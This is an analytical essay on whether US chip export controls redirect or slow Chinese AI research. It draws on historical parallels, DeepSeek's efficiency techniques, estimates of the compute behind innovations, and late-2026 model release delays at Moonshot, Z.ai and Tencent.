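For an AI lab, the two inputs might be chips and researchers. If researchers can't easily make up for missing chips, the elasticity of substitution (σ) is below 1, and a shortage encourages work on getting more out of each chip, as Hicks would predict. If they can, σ is above 1, and the lab gains more from making its researchers more productive. Nobody knows for certain which is true of AI, so answering the question takes data as well as theory.

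### British cotton during the American Civil War

Hanlon tested the model on the British cotton industry, which got 77% of its raw cotton from the American South in 1860 and 17% from India. When the Civil War began in April 1861, the Union Navy blockaded the Southern ports. British output fell by as much as half, and the mills turned to Indian cotton. Indian cotton was dirtier and its small seeds clung to the fibre, so machines built for American cotton handled it badly.

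Three kinds of machine did most of the cleaning: gins, which remove the seeds, openers and scutchers, which loosen and clean the fibres, and carding machines, which take out the remaining dirt. Hanlon counted the patents for these machines from 1855 to 1876 and compared them with patents for 19 other kinds of preparation and spinning technology. Before the war, the cleaning machines accounted for 4 to 6% of the patents. Their share rose above 15% during the war, peaked in 1863 and was back at 6% by 1867, while the other technologies showed no increase.

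The new machines also seem to have worked. Hanlon estimates that the waste from processing Indian cotton fell by 19 to 30% between 1862 and 1868. The price of Indian cotton relative to American cotton dropped at the start of the war but then recovered, even though Indian cotton was still much more plentiful than before. The relative prices of Brazilian and Egyptian cotton, which were too minor to attract much invention, showed no such recovery.

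This is strong evidence that a shortage can redirect invention, because the war had causes outside the industry, the data cover six years before it, and patents for other spinning technologies, which had nothing to do with Indian cotton, provide a comparison.

But British inventors were adapting machines to the cotton they could still get. The closest parallel in AI is writing software for Huawei's Ascend chips, or for the H800's slow links. The study offers less support for the idea that a chip shortage leads to algorithms that need less computing. The oil shocks of the 1970s may be a better comparison for that idea. Clancy's *When Extreme Necessity is the Mother of Invention* cites suggestive evidence that the US economy became less dependent on oil after prices jumped.

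### Chinese papers on efficiency

Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, looked for a comparable shift in Chinese AI research. They searched the titles and abstracts of AI preprints from 2022 to 2025 for six kinds of work: compressing models, fine-tuning only a small part of a model, faster inference, cheaper training, saving memory, and running models on phones and other small devices. For each kind of work and each quarter q, they calculated

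(CN_q − US_q) − (CN₀ − US₀),

where CN and US are the numbers of Chinese and American contributions and 0 stands for the third quarter of 2022, the last before the controls. They report that China's relative emphasis on efficiency increased after the controls, and they name compression, fine-tuning, inference and small devices among the areas that grew.

However, the formula compares numbers of contributions, so the measure can rise even if neither country devotes a larger share of its research to efficiency. Suppose Chinese researchers make 300 contributions on efficiency in the first quarter and Americans make 200. If all AI research in both countries then doubles, the figures become 600 and 400, and the gap grows from 100 to 200. Jin and colleagues report that China's AI publications grew sharply relative to America's, so some of the increase they found probably reflects that growth rather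 than a greater emphasis on efficiency.

They also count each author separately. A paper with eight authors at Chinese institutions adds eight to the Chinese total, so larger teams would raise the total without more papers.

The data start in January 2022, which leaves only three quarters before the controls, too few to show whether Chinese work on efficiency was already growing faster than American work. (The caption of the paper's chart gives the baseline as the third quarter of 2020, but the data don't go back that far.) ChatGPT came out less than two months after the first export rule and set off a worldwide rush into language models. Comparing China with the United States removes effects that were equal in both countries, but it doesn't remove the difference if the rush was larger in China.

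The search terms are also broad. They include "microcontroller", "IoT device" and "mobile devices", although the controls restrict chips for data centres, not phones. A model has to be small to run on a phone under any trade policy. Jin and colleagues don't list cheaper training or memory saving, which are closer to what DeepSeek did, among the areas that grew.

A more convincing test would compare the share of each country's AI papers that deal with efficiency, starting several years before 2022. It would also separate topics by the resource they save. For instance, if the October 2022 rule changed what researchers worked on, research on reducing traffic between chips should have grown more than research on compressing models for phones.

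### Copies of language-model code

Jin and colleagues also studied GitHub, the main website for sharing code. Developers there can "fork" a project, or copy it into their own account to use or change. The researchers tracked weekly forks around four events: the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, the export rules of October 2022 and October 2023, and a revision in December 2024. Across the four events, forks of language-model projects rose by 0.143 per project per week in the China group and by 0.012 in the US group. For every hundred projects, that is about fourteen more forks a week in the China group and one more in the US group.

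GitHub's records don't reliably show where a developer lives, so Jin and colleagues inferred location from the time of day of each fork. They assigned forks made in hours 0 through 17 to China and the rest to the United States, so the China group covers 18 of the 24 hours. If the hours are in universal time, as GitHub's timestamps are, that group includes the whole working day in India and most of Europe, and the morning in New York.

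If the increase were spread evenly over the day, the China group would gain three times as many forks as the US group. It reportedly gained about twelve times as many, so its longer time window alone doesn't explain the difference. But developers in India or Europe may account for some of the China group's increase.

Jin and colleagues also compared language-model projects with other projects, to rule out a general rise in GitHub activity. This check is useful, but it doesn't rule out the effect of language-model news that came out at the same time. For example, if the December 2024 window runs for five weeks after the rule, it includes the release of DeepSeek-V3.

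The CHIPS Act is an odd event to include, because it mainly subsidises chip-making in the United States and isn't an export control. In the study, the gap between the groups was widest around the export rules that directly limited access to computing. But forking a project takes a few seconds and requires no research. A developer might do it to secure a copy before losing access, which would be a response to the controls but not a change of research topic. The Chinese government had also been promoting open and collaborative innovation since 2015, long before the chip rules.

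### Companies under earlier sanctions

Han, Jiang and Mei (2026), in *Mapping U.S.–China Technology Decoupling*, studied how Chinese companies responded to earlier American restrictions. They combined patents from 2000 to 2021 with the accounts of listed companies. They measured how closely the two countries' technologies were connected by how often each country's patents cited the other's. In fields where the two countries were less connected, Chinese companies filed more patents but were less profitable and less productive.

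They then examined the Entity List, the US government's list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. Companies in the sanctioned sectors became less profitable and innovated less, as did downstream companies, which build on the sanctioned companies' technology. Upstream companies, whose technology the sanctioned companies build on, became more productive and did more original research.

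The data end in 2021, before the chip controls, and the Entity List, unlike those controls, names particular organisations. If the pattern carries over, the controls should spur more innovation at the Chinese companies that make chips and chipmaking tools than at the AI labs that have lost access to Nvidia's best products. This fits the amount of engineering that has gone into Huawei's systems. The pattern gives no reason to expect more innovation from DeepSeek, which is short of chips.

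### Does scarcity foster innovation?

The success of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 brought this question into American politics. *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), from the Washington think tank Brookings, argues that the controls may be speeding up China's progress because labs with plenty of computing power feel less pressure to use it well, whereas DeepSeek's engineers knew they could not simply add more chips. It concludes that Chinese engineers are innovating in ways that American engineers are not.

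RAND replies that if less computing power led to better innovation, start-ups with few chips would lead the field, and they don't. It adds that the controls had hardly taken effect when DeepSeek trained V3, because the company had bought A100s before the restrictions and H800s before the 2023 revision. DeepSeek's efficiency may have come from having so many chips early on.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek's Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* (2025) accepts that the controls forced DeepSeek to look for tricks to get the most out of its hardware. But it points out that nobody would advise Meta or OpenAI to give up 90% of their computing power to become more inventive. It argues that having many chips lets American researchers "focus on different kinds of problems", and credits this abundance for OpenAI's development of reasoning models.

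These replies are mostly about how much a lab discovers. RAND's point about start-ups is a good argument against the claim that scarcity makes a lab more innovative overall, but a start-up with few chips could work on different problems from Google without overtaking it. The Foundation for American Innovation's reply supports the claim that computing resources influence which problems labs choose, since the foundation believes that both abundance and scarcity do.

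Brookings' claim that export controls changed the direction of Chinese research is too broad when applied to specific techniques. Cohere was working on reinforcement learning without a value model, and Microsoft on 8-bit training, at the same time as DeepSeek or earlier. The claim is more plausible for multi-head latent attention, though that method doesn't reduce the need for what the H800 lacked.

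### What Liang Wenfeng has said

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, has given very few interviews. In the first, published in May 2023, he said his hedge fund, High-Flyer, had set up a separate company for large models because they were not directly related to finance, according to the translation of 暗涌Waves' *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023).

He was more specific in the July 2024 interview that ChinaTalk translated. Asked why DeepSeek had not copied the design of Meta's Llama, as most Chinese companies did, Liang said that its goal was artificial general intelligence (AGI), which required new model structures that would deliver more "with limited resources". He described this as groundwork for larger models. He estimated that Chinese labs needed four times as much computing as the best foreign ones, because their designs and training methods were weaker and they used data less efficiently.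 DeepSeek was trying to close this gap, so part of its work on efficiency was an attempt to catch up with foreign labs that Liang believed were already more efficient.

In the same interview, Liang said that money had never been DeepSeek's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". This is his clearest public statement about the controls, but he was answering a question about fundraising and didn't say that the bans had changed the company's research. He also said, "More investments do not equal more innovation", and argued that China lacked confidence and the knowledge of how to organise talented people, rather than capital.

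Liang said more to investors at a nearly four-hour online meeting in May 2026. A transcript leaked in July. *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's surprising philosophy revealed in leak* (Feng, 2026) reports that DeepSeek didn't confirm it, but *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么* (李 and 温, 2026) reports that an institution that had invested in the company vouched for it to a Chinese newspaper. The wording is less reliable than the substance because the transcript was machine-generated and has obvious errors. For instance, Huxiu's *梁文锋投资者交流会* (2026) gives the name of one of DeepSeek's models as "DDCP".

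李 and 温 report that Liang gave investors several reasons for DeepSeek's attention to cost. His staff are ordinary people who know users have to pay, so they want the models to be cheap. He also wants models that people can afford while computing is scarce in China, and that run on Chinese chips. Finally, a more efficient design lets a lab train a larger model with the same amount of computing. Liang thought big companies might not reason this way.

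The last reason links the shortage to the research more directly than anything Liang had said before. It also suggests that DeepSeek's aims are much like those of American labs. Liang told investors that he believed larger models were better, that he hadn't seen a limit to this, and that only a lack of computing power kept DeepSeek from building them. He next wants to solve continual learning, or how a model can keep learning after training, which he said researchers worldwide were studying. DeepSeek avoids video and 3D generation, but the reason he gave was that they contribute little to intelligence, not that DeepSeek lacks chips.

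An investor also asked what advantages Chinese models might have. Liang named cost, and said of American labs that "because they don't have to do it, they don't develop the capability", in the English translation by the consultancy Momentum Works. This is close to Brookings' argument. Earlier in the meeting, however, he gave another reason for the difference, one that would apply with or without export controls: commercial companies have little motive to make models very efficient, because low costs would make it hard to charge much.

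Liang's comparison with his Chinese rivals also suggests that the controls don't fully explain DeepSeek's efficiency. He said DeepSeek priced its models to recover the cost of the equipment within ten months, which others couldn't match. According to Huxiu, he thought costs at Alibaba or Tencent were probably several times as high. He had an obvious motive to flatter his own company in front of investors. But if he is even roughly right, companies under the same rules differ greatly in efficiency, so something besides the rules must account for the difference.

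### Other explanations

A shortage of money could also explain why DeepSeek economised. In 2026, when the company was raising 50 billion yuan, Liang told investors that even spending all of it would not pay for training a model as large as the largest in the world. He estimated that this would take 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or 200,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950s, not counting chips for research. His statements to investors don't fit his claim in 2024 that money had never been the problem. The controls may have raised the price of chips in China, so the shortage of money is hard to separate from the shortage of chips. Still, any company of DeepSeek's size would have had to economise.

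A shortage of money has also affected what DeepSeek's researchers work on. Liang said that high-quality data labelling costs the same in China as in the United States, and that DeepSeek couldn't afford as much of it as American labs. According to Momentum Works, about half of the company's core researchers were therefore working on data labelling. If that is accurate, it may be the largest shift in what DeepSeek's staff do, and chip controls don't directly explain it.

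It is unclear how short of chips DeepSeek has been. ChinaTalk reports that Dylan Patel, an analyst at SemiAnalysis, guessed in 2024 that it had access to more than 50,000 Hopper chips. According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, Liang said in the leaked transcript that larger Chinese internet companies needed Huawei's chips more than DeepSeek did, because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips". He described DeepSeek's purchases from Huawei mainly as support for the Chinese chip industry. An exact count of DeepSeek's chips would make the resource test much more informative.

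DeepSeek's interest in efficiency also predates the controls. Liang began buying thousands of Nvidia processors in 2021, according to the Financial Times account that Fortune (2025) cites, and told business partners that he wanted to build a cluster of 10,000 chips. High-Flyer chose slower links for that cluster to save money, so it already had experience working around them when the H800 came out, and the controls made that experience more valuable.

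The way DeepSeek treats its researchers may matter as much as the chips they use. In a 2024 interview translated by ChinaTalk, Liang said that the V2 team consisted mostly of recent graduates and doctoral students, none of whom had returned from abroad, and that anyone could use the training cluster without approval. ChinaTalk reports that by 2026, assigned tasks were supposed to take up no more than half of an employee's time, leaving the rest for their own projects. This freedom helps explain how one researcher's idea could become multi-head latent attention. The open access to the cluster also suggests that the chip shortage limited other work more than small experiments in 2024, since a lab that badly needed every chip would be unlikely to let people use them without permission.

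Liang himself puts little weight on exceptional talent. He describes his staff as ordinary people, and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI*, reports that he attributes China's lag behind the leading American labs mainly to computing power. But he does credit freedom to explore, saying that good ideas come when people have room to follow their curiosity.

Price competition explains the rest of the industry better than it explains DeepSeek. When DeepSeek released V2 in May 2024 at a very low price, Zhipu cut the price of a basic model within five days. ByteDance then matched DeepSeek's price with its best model, and Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent followed. Every Chinese company selling access to models then had a commercial reason to lower its costs. But V2 already used multi-head latent attention, so the price war can't have led DeepSeek to develop that technique. Liang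 also told investors that cutting DeepSeek's prices further would add little demand, and that doubling them would hardly reduce use. If so, competition puts less pressure on DeepSeek than its low prices suggest.

Finally, Chinese labs publish much of what leading American labs keep secret. A reader of the published research will therefore see more work on efficiency from Chinese labs than from American ones, even if both spend the same share of their time on it.

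Secrecy could also distort the paper counts of Jin and colleagues. If American companies stopped publishing their efficiency research after ChatGPT made it commercially valuable, China's lead in such papers would grow even if no researchers changed topic. Comparing only university researchers would reduce this problem, because academics in both countries still need to publish, but it would leave out companies, which the chip controls affect most.

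## Does a shortage of chips also slow discovery?

A chip shortage could push a lab towards efficient methods and still leave it with fewer discoveries of every kind. Suppose a lab runs 100 experiments a year, 30 of them on efficiency. If losing half its chips cuts the total to 50, and it devotes half of those to efficiency, efficiency takes up a larger share of its research, but the number of efficiency experiments falls to 25. Paper counts and patents mostly show the direction of research. The pace of research depends partly on how many chips a lab needs for the work it does before training the model it will release.

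### What V3's training cost leaves out

DeepSeek-V3 is famous for costing $5.576 million to train. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* arrives at that figure by assuming that an H800 rents for $2 an hour:

| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the context length | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

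DeepSeek says the total covers only the official training and excludes earlier research and experiments on designs, algorithms and data. The breakdown also has no line for training the R1-series model whose reasoning DeepSeek distilled into V3 during post-training.

A cluster of 2,048 chips takes 57 days to supply 2.788 million GPU-hours. In a year it supplies 17.9 million GPU-hours, which leaves about 15 million for other work, worth about $30 million at the same rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. It is unknown how many of those remaining hours DeepSeek used for research.

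Labs use chips in several ways before a final training run. In a small trial, researchers train a little model to see whether an idea works. In an ablation, they train otherwise identical models with and without one component. They also train a series of increasingly large models to work out how large the final one should be and how much text it needs. Some runs fail, like the 16-billion-parameter model that diverged when DeepSeek tried square blocks in FP8. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) note in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that researchers can test more ideas with more compute.

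DeepSeek tests new techniques on small models and then combines them in one large run. V3 took its attention and its mixture-of-experts design from V2, where DeepSeek had already tried them at scale, and added a new way to spread tokens evenly among the experts. Labs had usually added a penalty for uneven loads to the training objective, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead gives each expert a bias, which the router adds to the expert's score when it chooses. After every training step, the software lowers the bias of overloaded experts and raises that of underused ones. The bias affects only which experts the router picks, not how much their results count. (V3 keeps a very small penalty as a safeguard.)

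This idea took little compute to test. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimates that the experiments in the original paper took 2.76 × 10²¹ operations. V3's pretraining took about 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations, so its cluster, running at the same speed, could have completed all the experiments in an hour.

### How much computing an innovation takes

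Peter Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek's V3. For each one, Barnett added up the operations needed to train every model in the paper that introduced it, and noted the combined speed of the chips. Barnett then asked how many would have fitted under a strict cap.

About half of the 36 techniques would still have been possible under a cap on total operations at the level of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. The same is true of a cap on hardware at eight H100s. Nine of the 36 took very few operations, mostly because they are faster ways of doing the same calculation and don't require training a whole model. But some of those nine needed hundreds of chips, because testing a way to divide work among many chips requires many chips.

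Chinese labs have far more than eight H100s. Dividing Barnett's figures by the speed at which DeepSeek pretrained V3 shows how long the published experiments would have kept its cluster busy:

| Innovation | Operations | Time on the V3 cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, the design behind today's language models (2017) | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | 51 seconds |
| Microsoft's FP8-LM (2023) | 1.08 × 10²³ | 1.6 days |
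| Multi-head latent attention (2024) | 1.56 × 10²³ | 2.3 days |
| Multi-token prediction, the costliest in the list (2024) | 3.85 × 10²³ | 5.6 days |
| All 36 | 1.49 × 10²⁴ | 22 days |

All the experiments together used two fifths as much compute as V3's pretraining. On these numbers, a lab with a few thousand H800s had plenty of compute to invent things, which fits Liang's remark in 2024 that anyone at DeepSeek could use the cluster without approval. A team also needed months to get multi-head latent attention working, although the published experiments would take little more than two days on the V3 cluster, so people may have been scarcer than chips.

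The study draws on papers, which report successes, so it leaves out the compute used on failed ideas. If DeepSeek tried ten ideas that each needed as much compute as multi-head latent attention for every one that worked, a success would take over three weeks of the cluster's time instead of two days. Barnett calls the figures a lower bound on the compute researchers used, and says they also leave out later work to confirm that an idea works in larger models. The study doesn't cover post-training methods such as GRPO, and it can't include closed labs' unpublished work. But researchers with fewer chips would run smaller experiments and stop the unpromising ones sooner, so a cap might rule out less than the count suggests.

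Barnett concludes that export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries. That seems right for the period up to V3, but experiments are using more computation. The amount per innovation grew 2.5-fold a year, excluding the nine innovations that needed almost no operations. All five DeepSeek innovations on the list used more computation than training GPT-2 did, so a cap at that level would have blocked all five as published. If the trend continues, the median innovation in 2028 will need about 10²⁴ operations, or two weeks on the V3 cluster, and Barnett accepts that caps around that level may slow progress. A lab whose stock of chips grows more slowly than the computation its experiments need will be able to try fewer ideas each year.

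### Gains that appear only at scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, are more pessimistic about small labs. They measure an innovation by its compute-equivalent gain, which is 10 if a new method matches the old one with a tenth of the compute. They let this gain depend on how much compute a lab has, whereas earlier work usually treated it as a single number.

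The researchers trained small models, the largest with 29 million parameters, removing or replacing one component at a time. Most changes improved compute efficiency by a factor of less than 2, and those gains seemed to be the same at every model size. The big exception was the move from LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time, to Transformers. Transformers were 7.9 times as efficient at a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. Extrapolated to the compute budgets of 2023, the advantage is a factor of 352.

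The other exception is the rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more text. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most of any increase into the model. Two years later Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that the model and the text should grow together, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling after the model they trained. By 2023 this correction had produced a 3.7-fold gain. All the other improvements that Gundlach and colleagues included produced a combined 2.6-fold gain. Multiplying these by the gain from the first exception gives a total of about 3,360-fold since 2012. On a logarithmic scale, the two exceptions account for 88% of that total. For a very small training budget, the total gain is less than 100-fold, even with generous estimates for better data.

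DeepSeek's habit of testing on small models could therefore mislead it, because an idea that looks mediocre in a small model may prove valuable in a large one. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility of methods that make small models worse and large ones better, which a lab would discard after the first trial. Small models did mislead researchers in the case of Kaplan's rule, whose error was later traced partly to the size of the models behind it. Gains also don't always multiply. The separate gains from the tested changes, from LSTM to modern Transformer, multiply to 21.7x, but the changes together gave 7.9x. A lab that checks techniques one by one, as DeepSeek did for V3, can easily overestimate their combined gain.

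But the Transformer is weak evidence that discovery needs scale. It produced by far the largest gain in the study, yet its inventors' experiments would have taken less than a minute on DeepSeek's V3 cluster. Its advantage was already visible in small models, so a lab with few chips could have found it, though a lab with many chips would have benefited more. The Chinchilla experiments were much larger, at 1.05 × 10²³ operations, but would still have taken only a day and a half on the same cluster. A shortage would instead hide ideas that look bad until someone tests them with a lot of compute, and nobody knows how many such ideas exist.

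Researchers also dispute the size of the scale effect. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) fitted statistical models to historical results and judged the effect negligible. Gundlach and colleagues ran new experiments, but they extrapolated from tiny models to budgets of about 10²² operations, and their total is sensitive to how quickly LSTMs improve with scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) assumes in its main estimate that better algorithms raise capability by the same amount at every level of compute. If they instead make capability rise faster as compute grows, the labs with the most compute gain the most.

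In the usual model, a lab's capability is the quality of its algorithms, A, multiplied by its training compute, T, so doubling A doubles capability for any lab. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme alternative in which better algorithms help only while T is greater than A. A lab that has reached that limit gains nothing from a further discovery until it gets more chips. The paper treats it as established that progress has favoured large scale, but presents this model as a limiting case, not an estimate.

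DeepSeek was well inside the range of compute where the large gains appear, even if American labs were further along. Training V3 used nearly 300 times as much compute as the 2023 budget in Gundlach's calculation. Many of DeepSeek's techniques also fall outside the study, which stops at 2023 and counts only operations. DualPipe, for instance, shortens training without reducing the number of operations.

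### The delays of late 2026

A Chinese lab that rents chips abroad now faces a much tighter limit than DeepSeek did in 2024, because a US rule on remote access took effect on 19 November 2026. Reports of delays appeared within a week. The rule is one possible cause, and another is that US labs had made their models harder to distil at about the same time.

Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases. People familiar with the company told Reuters that the gap could grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times. Its next model, Kimi K4, would then come out around the middle of 2027. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* that Moonshot is trying to avoid this worst-case delay. It has stepped up efforts to rent chips in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chip makers. Moonshot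 seems to depend heavily on foreign data centres. Cornelißen (2026), in *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später*, cites a report that Nvidia chips abroad were crucial to developing Kimi K3. But one of Reuters' sources said that safeguards against distillation had already slowed Moonshot's work, and that the company had turned to Google's and Meta's models instead.

Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion parameters, in November but had not done so by the 26th. A source blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation. The new rule took effect in the second half of November, so it can hardly have caused the missed date, though an older shortage of chips may have contributed. Z.ai then hoped to finish by the end of the year, but the same source said the rule could push the launch into the first quarter of 2027 or later. The company is less exposed than Moonshot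 because its own data centre, which uses Chinese chips, is partly running.

Tencent provides better evidence about chips. On 18 November its president, Martin Lau, told analysts that the next version of its Hunyuan model would take longer to train and that the restrictions set "everyone back in China" (Ganglani, *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips*, 2026). Tencent had been releasing a major version about every two months (ifeng, *腾讯：受芯片限制，下一代模型训练需更长时间*, 2026). In August, before the rule, another executive, Tang Daosheng, had written in an internal publication that a severe shortage of computing power had slowed both training and products (郑, *腾讯高管回应“腾讯做AI慢了”质疑*, 2026). Neither report mentions distillation.

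Tang and Lau both had a reason to blame chips, since Tang was answering the criticism that Tencent had been slow in AI and Lau was explaining a delay to investors. The Hunyuan team also wants its next model to be much bigger, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent's Hunyuan AI Aims to Develop Bigger Next-Gen Models*, and a bigger model would take longer to train whatever the export rules. Money was probably not the main obstacle by November, since Tencent's capital spending had risen more than sixfold, but lower spending in earlier years may have contributed to the shortage Tang described.

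| Company | Delay | Evidence for chips | Evidence for blocked distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Kimi K4 possibly in mid-2027 | forecast if it loses overseas computing | has already slowed its work |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.5 missed November | possible further delay into 2027 | partly responsible so far |
| Tencent | next Hunyuan will take longer | statements in August and November | none reported |

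The two causes also interact. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters story based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, describes distillation as a way to offset the limits on chips. If so, a lab that can no longer distil needs more compute of its own when compute is harder to get, so adding up a separate delay for each cause would be misleading. The problem is worse for smaller companies because they have less money. An industry insider quoted in TMTPost's *算力告急，腾讯、阿里、字节、DeepSeek密集出招* (2026) said that Z.ai and Moonshot, unlike DeepSeek, can't yet afford to build clusters of 10,000 chips.

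All of these delays affected the release of large models, which is different from discovering new methods. A lab can run many small experiments with too few chips to train a 3-trillion-parameter model. While GLM-5.5 was delayed, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, whose looped design it had tested on a 30-billion-parameter model, a hundredth the size of GLM-5.5.

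## Who gains when a constrained lab publishes its methods?

A lab with few chips that discovers a new method gains on its rivals only until they use it too. DeepSeek describes most of its methods in public reports, so American labs can read about them as soon as anyone else. Whether DeepSeek's discoveries shorten the American lead therefore depends on how much American labs gain from them.

### A simple model of the lead

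Suppose that a lab's capability depends only on its effective compute, meaning the calculation its chips provide multiplied by how efficiently its methods use them. If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year at both labs, the follower reaches the leader's present level after

lead in years = log(E_leader ÷ E_follower) ÷ log g,

where E is each lab's effective compute. Take a leader with 10 times as many chips as the follower and equally good methods, and let effective compute grow 10-fold a year. The lead is then one year. Now the follower finds a method that triples its efficiency.

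| Gain for the follower | Gain for the leader | Ratio of effective compute | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 10 | 1 year |
| 3x | none | 3.3 | 0.52 years |
| 3x | 3x | 10 | 1 year |
| 3x | 1.3x | 4.3 | 0.64 years |
| 3x | 5x | 16.7 | 1.22 years |

A method that gives a threefold gain takes almost six months off the lead if only the follower uses it, regardless of the number of chips. If the leader had 100 times as many chips, for example, the lead would still fall from 2 years to 1.52. But once the leader gets the full threefold gain too, the lead returns to its original length.

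The leader might gain less because it already has plenty of what the method saves, such as bandwidth between chips, or because the method works less well in larger models. But it might gain more, since Gundlach and colleagues found that some improvements help more at larger scale.

The result is different if the leader gains little because it already had a similar method in secret. Suppose its own method had multiplied its effective compute by 2.3. The leader then started with a 23-fold advantage in effective compute and a lead of 1.36 years. Once both labs have the threefold method, the lead falls to one year rather than 0.64 years.

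The model makes strong assumptions and ignores data, engineering skill and distillation, any of which can help a follower advance without more chips. It assumes both labs grow at the same rate, but a follower that grows only fivefold a year, perhaps because it can't buy enough chips, needs 1.43 years to reach the leader's present level. It also assumes that the method saves training compute, but multi-head latent attention (MLA) mainly saves memory when a language model generates text. MLA therefore speeds up training only in reinforcement learning, where the language model has to generate many answers. Finally, the follower keeps its advantage until the leader has had time to build the new method into a language model.

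The growth rate is illustrative, and the result is sensitive to it. If effective compute grew fourfold a year, the same chips would give a lead of 1.66 years, and a method only the follower had would shorten that lead by 0.79 years.

### Access and performance

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) divides the benefits of efficiency into two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance becomes cheaper, so more people can reach it. Training a program to recognise images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given budget buys a better model. With a method that triples efficiency, a lab with $1 million can train a model that used to cost $3 million, and a lab with $1 billion can train one that would have cost $3 billion.

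In their notation, a lab that invests i dollars gets a model with performance

p = f_a(f_h(i)),

where f_h converts money into operations and f_a converts operations into performance. Export controls lower f_h for Chinese labs alone, because their money buys fewer or worse chips. A published method raises f_a for every lab that can use it.

If all labs have equal access to better methods, the biggest spenders reach each new capability first, and they have moved on to the next one by the time smaller labs get there. Tasks with a maximum score are an exception. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so the leaders had hardly any room to improve while everyone else caught up.

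Pilz and colleagues then drop the assumption of equal access. They expect the largest labs to discover many methods first, because those labs can hire the best researchers, and to publish less and less. OpenAI described the design, data and training of GPT-2 in 2019 but revealed almost nothing about GPT-4 in 2023. Such secrecy lengthens the largest labs' lead. DeepSeek doesn't fit this pattern, because it was a follower that discovered new methods and then published them.

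### Amodei's argument and the replies

Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, an American lab that competes with DeepSeek. Days after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, he argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that cheaper training doesn't lead labs to spend less. He wrote that companies value a smarter model so highly that "the gains in cost efficiency end up entirely devoted to training smarter models".

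Amodei calls such gains compute multipliers. He wrote that every leading lab regularly finds small ones of about 1.2x, sometimes one of about 2x, and once in a while one of about 10x. He guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold a year. He also judged V3 to be about a factor of two behind the American models on the curve relating training cost to quality. Together, these estimates imply that a model like V3 could cost an eighth as much as year-old American models and still be on trend.

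Amodei expected both American and Chinese labs to apply DeepSeek's methods to training runs costing billions of dollars. This corresponds to the case in the model above where both labs gain threefold and only chips determine the lead.

But Amodei also believed that DeepSeek was not far behind its rivals in chips. It reportedly had 50,000 Hopper chips, which he guessed was within a factor of two or three of what the major American labs had. He concluded that the controls were not the main reason for its innovations. With growth of 10-fold a year, having two or three times as many chips gives a lead of only four to six months, and a method that tripled efficiency would cancel that lead if only the lab with fewer chips had it. Amodei's case for the controls depended on the gap growing. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans to need millions of chips in 2026 or 2027, and he thought well-enforced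 controls could keep China from getting that many.

The Foundation for American Innovation made a similar argument that week, writing that large oil reserves would have become more valuable if Henry Ford had found a way to drive ten times as far on the same fuel. It also expected models of GPT-4's quality to spread everywhere as training became cheaper, so it accepted the access effect as well.

The Brookings argument that the controls may speed up China's progress is mostly about where methods come from, while Amodei's is about who ends up using them. Both could be right, since the controls could make DeepSeek more inventive and American labs could then use its inventions on many more chips.

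A commenter on *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a LessWrong forum post linking to Amodei's essay, asked whether he had played down R1-Zero, DeepSeek's experiment in teaching a model to reason without worked examples. The commenter also wondered whether the big labs already knew this would work. Amodei treats R1 as essentially a repeat of OpenAI's o1, and only OpenAI could say whether that is fair to R1-Zero.

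The weakest point in Amodei's argument is the assumption that a method helps the leader as much as the follower. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), a report on the company's first reasoning model built from scratch, warns that the apparent benefits of new methods often shrink as compute grows. That supports the case where the leader gains only 1.3x, but the work by Gundlach and colleagues suggests that the benefits of a few large improvements grow with compute. The methods that well-supplied labs have adopted from DeepSeek are better evidence than either generalisation.

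### What Mistral took

DeepSeek's designs spread slowly at first. According to Raschka, V3 was widely noticed and adopted only after R1 came out. The closest copy outside China is Mistral Large 3, a French model from December 2025. Its developer, Mistral AI, reports that it has 675 billion parameters and uses 41 billion of them at a time (*Mistral Large 3*, 2025). The table compares it with V3, using specifications from the website ApX.

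| | DeepSeek-V3 | Mistral Large 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 61 | 61 |
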